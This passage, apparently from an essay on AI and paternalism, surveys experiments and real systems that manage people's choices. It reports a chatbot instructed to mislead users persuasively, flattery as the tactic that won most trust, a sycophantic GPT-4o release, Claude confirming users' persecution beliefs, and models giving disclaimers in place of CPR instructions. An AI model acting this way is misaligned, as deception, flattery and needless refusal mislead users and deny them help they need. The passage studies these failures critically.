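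Without the fine, a student always earns more by defecting, although two students who both cooperate earn more than two who both defect. The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects against a cooperator. A student can then expect to earn more by cooperating, but only if they are more than about 94 per cent sure that their partner will cooperate too.

Over the first ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32 to 7 per cent. The students then voted on whether to introduce the fine. In some randomly chosen groups, the computer followed the majority. In the others, it ignored the votes and decided at random. Everyone learned whether there would be a fine and whether the vote had decided it, and then played ten more rounds.

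In the next round, 72 per cent of students cooperated where the vote had brought in the fine and 50 per cent where the computer had imposed it. These groups are not directly comparable, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want one, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated if the vote had introduced it and 58 per cent if the computer had, although the payoffs were the same. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent.

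Among supporters of the fine, the gap stayed between 20 and 32 points in all ten rounds. Opponents also cooperated more under a voted fine for a few of the middle rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this effect faded.

The gap might arise because students who see a fine pass by vote learn that at least half their group wanted it, and so expect more cooperation. In 2009 the researchers ran more sessions, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but told some students that at least two people in their group had voted for it. Of the supporters who were told this, 62.5 per cent cooperated, so the information accounts for only about a fifth of the original gap. The researchers suggest that choosing a rule together may also establish a norm or help people coordinate.

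A paternalist could reply that the fine raised cooperation more than the chance to choose it did. Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it, and Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that difference to the fine itself and a quarter to the students' having chosen it. A paternalist could also point out that nearly half the students voted against a rule that would have made cooperation easier.

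A ruler deciding whether to consult people needs the results for all the consulted groups, including those that rejected the fine. These can be calculated from the published figures. In the first round after the vote, 43 per cent of the students whose votes counted cooperated, compared with 50 per cent of those who had the fine imposed on them. Over all ten rounds, cooperation was higher among the students whose votes counted, at 37 per cent compared with 33 per cent. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Consulting people made the fine work better where it passed, but the groups that rejected it roughly cancelled out this gain.

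The effect may also be limited to certain kinds of rule. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed it in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but found no such effect in a new experiment, where people did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps a vote matters mostly when people have to guess what others will do. Growers who share a river have to do this, since one in Harle who takes only his share loses out if his neighbours cheat. Tomas can follow a rule about what he may eat without guessing what anyone else will do. If so, the finding is a good argument for letting the two towns vote on the water, but provides little evidence about purely paternalist rules.

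The fine was the same in both conditions, so a more capable machine could not close the gap just by choosing better rules, though it might in other ways. The experiment compared the vote with a random draw, and students might have cooperated more with a ruler who explained the fine, or less with one they resented. A machine could also punish every defection so heavily that nobody needed to trust anyone else, and a vote might then add very little.

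### What people give up to keep a decision

Many people would rather make a decision than hand it over. They may value deciding for its own sake or just think they will decide better. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to tell these motives apart.

In a made-up example, Tomas can manage his savings himself and expect to make 100 euros, or let an adviser manage them and expect to make 110 at the same risk. If he agrees that the adviser would earn more but keeps control anyway, he is in effect paying 10 euros for the right to decide. The large majority of the people Bartling and colleagues tested valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefits.

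In the error model of paternalism, this means that *a*, the loss from having somebody else choose, is usually greater than zero. Self-determination theory would predict the same. But the experiment measured what people want, and a hedonist would say that Tomas has wasted 10 euros unless he enjoys being in charge. It also can't show how large the loss would be for decisions about marriage or medical treatment, which researchers can't assign in a laboratory. Some people may also like being in charge of things in general, which is different from wanting to run their own lives.

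A better machine would not make people care less about deciding for themselves, but they would give up more money by doing so. If the adviser could make Tomas 1,000 euros instead of 110, he might well hand over his savings and be glad he did. So the finding suggests that people would lose something by accepting a superhuman manager, not that they would refuse one. A manager that considered only their money would overlook this loss.

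### Managers who see themselves in others

Doctors, officials and parents regularly restrict other people's choices without knowing much about what those people want. To find out what they go by instead, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which options would be available to somebody else. Each option was a pair of payments, and one of the menus looked like this:

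- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The managers (called "choice architects" in the paper) could remove any of the options as long as they left one. They could also write the other person a message, or put a red asterisk beside an option to advise against it. A manager who merely thought the third option was a bad idea could therefore say so without removing it. The managers earned nothing from their decisions about other people. Removing an option also couldn't spare anyone a struggle with temptation, because the other person ranked all three options without knowing which were available.

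About 38 per cent of the managers never removed an option. Overall, managers removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. When they restricted somebody, they usually said the smaller menu was better for that person, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." But in about a quarter of these cases they said it was worse for the person, which is hard to reconcile with a paternalist motive.

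Removing the third option is easy to defend, since anyone who takes it gives up €9 in total to have €4 today. The usual defence is that people can't resist immediate cash. Ambuehl and colleagues tested whether this was the managers' reason by delaying all the payments on some menus by a week, which meant nobody could get cash immediately. The managers restricted people just as much. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, which makes this paternalism about ends as well as means.

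Their disapproval matched their own habits. A few days earlier, each manager had made their own choices between earlier and later payments. Among those who restricted others at all, the most patient managers let people take about €1 less today than the least patient managers did, when the largest possible difference was €5. The managers acted as if their own ideals were right for everybody. If they had been generalising from their own weaknesses, like a smoker who supports a ban on cigarettes, the impatient ones would have been stricter. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about real policies. For example, lighter drinkers were more willing to raise alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

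The managers were also wrong about what other people would do. Those who restricted others tended to assume that other people were like them, so the least patient expected people to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. They were all predicting the choices of the same population, so they could not all be right. As a result, 30 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. (On average the managers made the opposite mistake. They expected to overrule about 10 per cent of people and would actually have overruled about 6.)

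The managers did pay attention to information when they had it. They were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and regretful than with those who were impatient and happy about it. The study did not measure whether the restrictions left anyone better off, so it shows that the managers misjudged what others would choose, but not that they were wrong to value patience.

A capable machine could avoid the first error by using records of what thousands of people had chosen, instead of guessing from one manager's own preferences. It could probably predict each person's choice better than any of the managers in Cologne. But its standard for how patient people ought to be would most likely come from the people who designed and trained it. If those people are like the managers in Cologne, they will tend to treat their own habits as good for everyone.

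The managers at least disagreed with each other, but a single machine would apply the same ideal of patience to everyone. One way to avoid this is to let the people affected judge the results, as the players did when they voted on the AI's rules for sharing money.

### Accepting an AI's wrong answers

If a machine's ideals or predictions are wrong, people will have to notice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how well people catch an AI's mistakes on questions with definite answers. They gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

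A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, running the now well-outdated GPT-4o, as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people did not consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

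Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The results show that participants followed the assistant, but not how hard they thought first. Participants rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so some must have been checking. Others may have checked and found the explanation convincing, particularly since the wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway.

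Following the assistant was also not a bad strategy. It was right about half the time, and averaging the two results gives 51 per cent, which is better than people did alone. If they had kept using it the same way, it would have helped them as long as it was right on more than about 36 per cent of the questions. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. A defender of machine rule could find these results encouraging, since people who readily follow a good machine will do well.

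The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have little reason to check their answers or ask anybody else. People with the assistant were 77 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 per cent for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant gave them more wrong answers. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice from an AI also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

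Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments. In one, they put people under time pressure. In the other, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. Neither change got rid of the pattern, although payment and feedback may have weakened it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

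### Learning whether to trust an adviser

Even if people don't catch every mistake an adviser makes, they might learn over time that it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with advisers that were wrong every time.

In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, many about physics or probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was really the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and asked it to be as persuasive as possible. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it always argued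 against the student's original answer.

Students sided with the adviser on this last question 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. They learned from its record, but not nearly enough. Given how unsure they were, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Because each question had only two answers, an adviser that was always wrong was as useful as one that was always right, if students did the opposite of what it recommended.

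Most students in the last group did not do that, although they knew the adviser was unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had said something incorrect at 5.6 on average. Across all the groups, talking to the adviser raised students' confidence on the final question from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

Without feedback, people did not learn to tell helpful AI advisers from unhelpful ones, even though they had full conversations with both. In the paper's headline figures, people who received feedback followed a helpful AI 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 per cent. Those who received none followed the helpful one 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent.

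This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a managed population to monitor its manager. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, have several possible causes, or never come at all, as with many political and personal questions. The people of Sund would soon find out if a machine built a bad flood barrier, but they might never find out whether it was right to make them drop their grievance, because nobody can rerun the last thirty years with the grievance left in place.

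The students also could not tell mistakes from deception. Those whose adviser had always been wrong rated it 5.7 out of 7 for making honest errors and 5.9 for following instructions to mislead them. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them, and it could have given the right answers if asked. People ruled by a machine would need to distinguish mistakes from deception to know whether to give it better information or replace it.

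People might be more careful with a human ruler. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent, and a good record increased their trust in the AI more than in the human. Across the conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This suggests that an AI could win people's trust partly by being pleasant, whatever its record.

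These results are limited in several ways. The conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, and the students had nothing to lose by being wrong. People would probably look harder at a machine's proposal to cut off their water. The researchers had also told the model to persuade, whereas most assistants do not try to persuade people on every question. In both sets of experiments, people received advice but made the final decision themselves. Someone who delegates a decision completely may never work out their own answer to compare with the machine's, so these studies could understate how hard it would be to judge a machine that makes the decisions.

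A far more capable machine would rarely get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, so people would usually be wise to follow it on such questions. But its remaining mistakes would be harder to spot, because they would concern questions people could not answer themselves, and the machine could give better explanations for its wrong answers. If it tried to deceive people, its greater ability would help it succeed. This weakness in human judgement therefore seems likely to matter more as machines improve, unlike the managers' poor guesses in Cologne, which better data could correct.

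The feedback results also suggest a partial remedy, since the students distrusted the bad adviser more when somebody else told them the right answers. A society could try having independent auditors or rival AI systems check the governing AI's forecasts against what happened and publish the results. That would work for forecasts about rivers and harvests, but not for questions of value.

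## Deployed systems that look after users and handle disputes

Some systems look after people or help settle their disputes every day, unlike the mediators and advisers in laboratory experiments, which stopped working when the experiment ended. The people these systems affect never volunteered for a study. Somebody chose a goal for each system, and we can usually find out who could refuse it and whether anyone checked that people were better off.

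### What two companies want from their chatbots

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they train their chatbots to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's principles, mostly by describing the character the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 and explained why in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

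Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that seems wrong, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way. If the user adds that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to mention their stress. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if users would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. When someone comes for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the other support in their life.

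The reflection test is a small version of coherent extrapolated volition. It carries less risk here because Claude mostly acts on the result by changing what it says, but somebody still has to judge what a user would endorse. Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, rather than on its own idea of what is good for people. That wisdom is fairly consistent about flattery and manipulation, but much less so about cases such as a woman who wants help with a letter cutting off her father. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that Claude's constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend basing them on human rights law. This would help with privacy or discrimination, but human rights law offers little guidance on whether or how to help with the woman's letter.

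The five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Model Spec is more explicit about paternalism than Anthropic's document. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse".

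OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may point this out and help her think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. Under this rule, an assistant could ask the woman with the furious note to her brother whether she wants to wait until morning, but it could not secretly withhold the note.

The company applies the same idea to more ordinary tasks. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when the model helps someone compare job offers, it may assume he still wants the predictable hours he once mentioned, as long as it states the assumption and lets him correct it.

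A harder case is a user who has told the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says that if he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask whether he wants to make an exception and place the order if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking. In thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, or at least make the rule a considerable nuisance to undo. Pettit's drinker had a tighter arrangement of this kind, since he could get his key back only at a day's notice. OpenAI's rule lets the user lift the restriction immediately, which protects people from being stuck with instructions they have outgrown but does little for anyone who will always ask for an exception.

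The two documents also differ in how much they leave to judgement. Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to fixed rules, though it admits that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. It warns that training Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. OpenAI relies more on stated principles. For someone worried about paternalism, the advantage of stated principles is that users can look up what the model is supposed to do and complain if it does something else.

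Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its chatbot to rule people. OpenAI (2025) ruled out using its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps these red lines. Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight of AI above its other ethical principles for now, because training may have given Claude mistaken values that nobody has noticed.

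The companies chose these goals themselves. OpenAI reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the points on which they disagreed. OpenAI decided what to do with the answers, as Anthropic did in its similar consultation. Users can refuse much of what a chatbot offers by giving it other instructions or going elsewhere, but this is harder when the chatbot is part of another company's product. Anthropic lets such companies restrict what Claude will do, and notes that users may not be able to see the companies' instructions.

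Most of the published testing checks whether the models follow the rules, not whether the rules do people any good. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented the company's own tests of how closely its models follow the document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, tested models against their makers' published rules, using each maker's own models as judges. Anthropic's models complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Newer models have long since replaced these, and the researchers picked prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so the figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use.

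Following a rule can be very different from helping someone. In one of their examples, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved a life, because OpenAI at the time told its models to respond to dangerous situations with a disclaimer and generic safety advice.

### The case for building AI to help people flourish

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think developers should aim to do more than avoid harm. They compare AI alignment to twentieth-century psychology, in which psychologists became good at diagnosing illness but could not tell from their diagnoses what a good life was. Similarly, a chatbot could pass every safety test and still leave people slightly worse off over years of use, in ways that are hard to measure.

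Laukkonen and colleagues base part of their case on how companies train chatbots. Companies often reward the answers that people rate more highly, but people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to one they understand. Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that safety rules already contain unstated values. For instance, a model will refuse to help build a bomb but may help make a factory farm more efficient. As AI systems take on more varied work, developers will find it harder to list every harm in advance, whereas a system that aimed at people's good might behave well in situations that no rule covers. The researchers also hypothesize that such a system might stop flattering people without a separate rule against flattery. They support this with evidence that building up people's strengths can reduce psychiatric symptoms, which makes the idea reasonable to try but is weak evidence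 about language models.

Laukkonen and colleagues deny that this amounts to paternalism. They argue that people who consult a doctor or a lawyer benefit from better judgement than their own but keep the final choice, an arrangement they call "scaffolded autonomy". The comparison works for a patient who can seek a second opinion. But they also compare their programme to public health, where officials put fluoride in the water without asking each resident. A company that sets a chatbot's default behaviour for hundreds of millions of people may be more like those officials than like a doctor.

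Laukkonen and colleagues ask which values a system should promote, and who has the standing to specify them: the developer, the business that deploys it, an institution, a community or the user. They also ask how users could meaningfully consent, and how to train a model for flourishing without producing manipulation or uniform moralising. They worry that training data will reflect "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco".

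They propose dividing the authority, so that individuals and communities would decide what their systems aim at, under many centres of oversight instead of one. One person could choose a tool that simply followed instructions, and another could choose a system that held her to her long-term goals. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not assume that people's wishes would converge if extrapolated far enough.

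This deals fairly well with the San Francisco problem, but individual and community control can conflict. A seventeen-year-old in a strict religious family might use an assistant that her congregation has adapted to its own teaching. This protects the congregation from the developers' values but may leave her unprotected from the congregation's. A system that depends on consent is also less likely to reach the people who most need help. A man who talks to a flattering chatbot for six hours a day could choose a system that encourages him to see his friends, but he is probably among the least likely to do so.

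There is little evidence yet on whether such systems would work. Laukkonen and colleagues note that tests of positive outcomes are only beginning to appear.

### When users like what harms them

Anthropic researchers have tried to measure how often the company's chatbot, Claude, weakens people's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might distort users' beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values.

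| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 | about 770 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | about 480 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | about 170 |

Milder cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters than when they asked for technical help. In the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that others were persecuting them, passed definite moral judgement on partners after hearing only one side, or wrote complete messages that people seem to have sent word for word. Some users came back to say they regretted a message because it had not sounded like them. Christie's worry about professionals who steal conflicts fits these cases well, although these users handed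 over their conflicts themselves.

Users rated these conversations higher than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's judgement or wording, presumably because the results disappointed them, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that trained its chatbot on user ratings would therefore get the least warning about users who were adopting false beliefs.

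These are rates of potential harm. The researchers could not see what people did after the conversation, so some of those users may have checked with a friend and been fine, while others may have been harmed in ways the chat didn't show. What counts as someone's own value judgement is also a philosophical question, and the researchers used a classifier to decide it. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether she was wrong to leave her husband. If Claude gives her a verdict, it may be doing her thinking for her. If it declines because it thinks she ought to work this out alone, it is withholding what she asked for on the grounds that this is better for her. A good friend might do either, but would usually explain why.

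OpenAI had already seen training guided by approval produce an absurdly flattering model. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, and the new version praised bad business ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The flattery broke the company's own rules, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, so the written goal was not at fault.

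OpenAI explained in its account of the episode that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well in the usual tests before release, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the test and trial results. In effect, it had used the ordinary check on paternalism, asking users whether they were happy, and was misled by their answers.

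ChatGPT users could not keep the earlier version during those three days. In August 2025 users had the opposite complaint. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer, less effusive model, and so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some users described the loss as losing a friend. A company that removes such a model for its users' sake overrides their wish to keep it.

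Few studies have measured whether chatbots leave people better off. In one, Fang and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

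In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that, for the sake of users' well-being, the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over articles and videos from businesses and media. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, while passively reading or watching may not be. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

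To put this into practice, engineers had to decide what counted as meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had obtained internal documents, reported that a "like" was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the people were. A cake recipe with 120 likes would score 120, while a rumour about a new hostel with 20 angry faces and 10 substantial comments would score 100 + 300 = 400. The rumour would therefore spread further, even if every comment were an insult.

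Facebook's own researchers found much the same thing in practice. They warned that misinformation and hostile or violent material were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative to be seen. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own conduct, so that figure is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the researchers' other findings.

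The documents also suggest a commercial motive. People had been commenting and posting less during 2017, which worried the company, and a ranking that rewarded comments seemed likely to reverse the decline. So the company may have announced a paternalist goal while the points system, which was all the engineers could optimise, served a commercial one.

Data scientists proposed fixes. Facebook reduced the weight it gave to predicted reshares for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the reduction if it materially lowered the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. By then, the company was partly pursuing the measure instead of the purpose it was meant to serve. The company told the *Journal* that any algorithm risks promoting some harmful content, that people will always find ways to exploit a ranking, that it had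 a team working on this, and that political divisions existed long before Facebook. All of this is true, but it does not address the charge that the original ranking change made things worse.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook later cut the value of the angry-face reaction to zero, in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active on the site as before.

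Users had little say in this. They could choose a feed in time order, but the setting did not last, and most never tried it. The documents that became public mainly concern what people clicked on and posted, rather than whether they benefited. The nearest thing to an outside test of benefit is an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), who paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018, ten months after the change. Those who left became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, and also knew less about the news. This does not isolate the effect of the new ranking, since Facebook might have been just as bad for people before it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the change had made the site good for them. Later controlled experiments that rearranged feeds had the small effects on hostility described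 earlier.

### A small claim in British Columbia

Online dispute systems aim more modestly to give people a decision they can afford. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, is a public tribunal that conducts nearly all its business online. It opened in 2016 to handle disputes in blocks of flats, and in 2017 it added small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars.

Suppose a woman pays a builder $2,400 for a fence, and it falls down in the first storm. Her claim would go like this:

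1. She answers questions in the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous program built from lawyers' knowledge. It explains her rights and offers tools such as a template for a letter to the builder. Many people stop here.
2. If the letter fails, she files a claim online and pays a fee. The tribunal issues a notice, which goes to the builder.
3. The builder normally has 14 days to respond. If he ignores the notice, she can ask for a decision without him.
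4. The two can negotiate directly, and if that does not work, a human case manager tries to help them agree. The tribunal can turn an agreement into a binding order.
5. If they do not agree, both submit their evidence and arguments, usually in writing, and a tribunal member decides.
6. She can enforce the order through the courts, as if a judge had made it.
7. The loser can ask the province's Supreme Court for judicial review, normally within 60 days. The judge considers whether the process was fair and the decision legally defensible, and does not usually hear the dispute afresh. Until 2022, people who lost a small claim could object and take the case to an ordinary court instead.

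The software informs people, and humans mediate and decide. In the valley of Harle and Sund, this system could deal with a broken sluice gate but would have no remedy for the cemetery. However, its founding statute requires it to consider relationships that will continue after the case ends, which courts often neglect.

The tribunal has also had to decide whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after his flight, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about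 $812, an amount few customers would hire a lawyer to recover.

The legislature chose the tribunal's goal, so voters can change it. Individuals have less freedom, because a claimant with a small claim generally has to use the tribunal rather than a court, and a respondent who refuses to take part may lose by default. Both can reject any settlement that the case manager suggests. Requiring people to resolve a claim that one has made against the other is an ordinary function of a state, not paternalism.

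Unlike most courts, the tribunal surveys its users and publishes the results, and most who reply say it treated them fairly. But the surveys leave out people who gave up at the Solution Explorer and many who never responded to a claim, and satisfaction cannot show whether the tribunal decided correctly. A proper test would compare similar claims in the tribunal and the courts, following both sides until the winner had been paid.

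### Mediation by Chinese courts

Chinese authorities want as many disputes as possible to end without a trial. Officials call this the "Fengqiao experience", after a district in Zhejiang province that Mao Zedong praised in 1963 for handling conflicts locally. Courts now send many disputes to mediators before formally accepting them as cases. The Supreme People's Court reported that mediation at this stage settled about 12 million disputes in 2023.

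AI helps at several stages of a dispute. On Zhejiang's online platform, for example, unresolved disputes move from consultation to evaluation, mediation, arbitration and finally a lawsuit. A worker owed wages can question an automated adviser, which draws on laws and earlier judgments. The evaluation stage estimates how a court would probably rule. A human mediator then talks to both sides, often by video, and software can suggest similar cases or draft the agreement. If the parties ask a court to confirm the agreement, it becomes enforceable.

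Telling both sides what a court would probably do can help them settle sensibly, since neither will hold out for something it could never win. But the forecast weakens the position of anyone with an unusual case. If courts have rarely sided with delivery drivers, the system will predict that the next driver is likely to lose, he will settle for less, and no court will get the chance to reconsider. Coser would say that society loses a useful warning when such disputes don't reach court.

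Chinese law makes this kind of mediation voluntary. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that allows AI only to assist judges, not to decide in their place, and lets people decline its help or stop using it at any time. Refusing may still be hard in practice. In 2011, the legal scholar Carl Minzner described how officials judged courts partly by how many cases they mediated, which gave judges a reason to press reluctant parties into agreements. Judges could easily use an AI forecast to increase that pressure.

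The Party and the courts chose the goal, which is largely social stability. This can lead officials to look for quarrels that nobody has brought to them. After a driver killed 35 people in Zhuhai in November 2024, apparently in anger over his divorce settlement, the national leadership told local governments to find and defuse disputes early. Protecting strangers from such an attack is not paternalism. But visiting a couple because their arguments might become dangerous restricts them on the basis of a prediction, which would have to be very accurate to justify the visit.

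The official figures count settlements and time saved. They do not show how many people felt they had a real choice, or how many agreements left the weaker side with less than it was legally entitled to. Outsiders have difficulty checking this because mediation is usually private.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's AI, Diella ("sun" in Albanian), has the highest title of any of these systems. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. The state's information agency developed it with Microsoft, using an OpenAI language model. It helped people find and request official documents, at first in text and later with a voice and the image of a woman in traditional dress.

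In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions about tenders and make them completely free of corruption. A week later, in a video played in parliament, its avatar said it was not there to replace people, while the opposition protested. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning assistants for his party's members of parliament.

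Diella has almost no legal standing as a minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so a human answers for whatever it does. Its documented work was also much more limited than its title suggests. The government credited Diella with helping to issue about 36,600 documents through the website, but in Diella's first months in office the government produced no public record of a contract it had awarded. On the five degrees of machine involvement, Diella had mostly informed people and processed their requests, although the government described it as a machine that makes decisions.

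Even if Diella did award contracts, that would not be paternalism, since honest tenders protect taxpayers from officials and bidders. But Rama's argument that a machine could be trusted where people could not is very close to the case for machine rule. It looked optimistic by December 2025, when a court put the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. The suspicions concerned the officials, not the software, and an investigation does not establish guilt. But whoever maintains such a system can choose its data, write its criteria and decide which tenders it sees, so people who can no longer bribe the minister might bribe the technicians instead.

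Albanians voted in May 2025, four months before Rama announced the appointment, so they had no chance to vote on it. They can remove him, and Diella with him, at the next election. But a company that loses a tender needs the reasons for the decision and a human authority it can appeal to well before then. To test whether Diella has improved procurement, the government could compare prices, numbers of bidders and successful complaints before and after it took over, and let outsiders see the data. The number of documents people downloaded from the website cannot show whether tenders became less corrupt.

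## Population studies and opinion surveys

Nobody has lived under a government run by AI, but human governments have often managed people for what they said was their own good. Indigenous peoples have experienced a great deal of this, and researchers have followed some of them for years, much longer than a laboratory experiment lasts.

### Income management in Australia

In 2007 the Australian government began to control how people in Aboriginal communities of the Northern Territory spent their welfare payments. Under this policy, income management, the government usually reserved half of each payment for essentials such as food and housing. People could not spend that half on alcohol, tobacco, gambling or pornography. Most spent it with a BasicsCard, a debit card that worked only in approved shops and could not be used to withdraw cash. The policy covered everyone on welfare in 73 Indigenous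 communities and a number of smaller places, however they had spent their money before. The government suspended its Racial Discrimination Act to introduce the policy.

Schurer (2018), an economist who studied the scheme, quotes the minister Mal Brough, who wanted less cash spent on substance abuse and gambling and more of the money meant for children to reach them. Protecting children from their parents' drinking is not paternalism, but the scheme also covered pensioners and adults without children. It was hard paternalism towards these groups because it restricted them regardless of how well they understood their choices.

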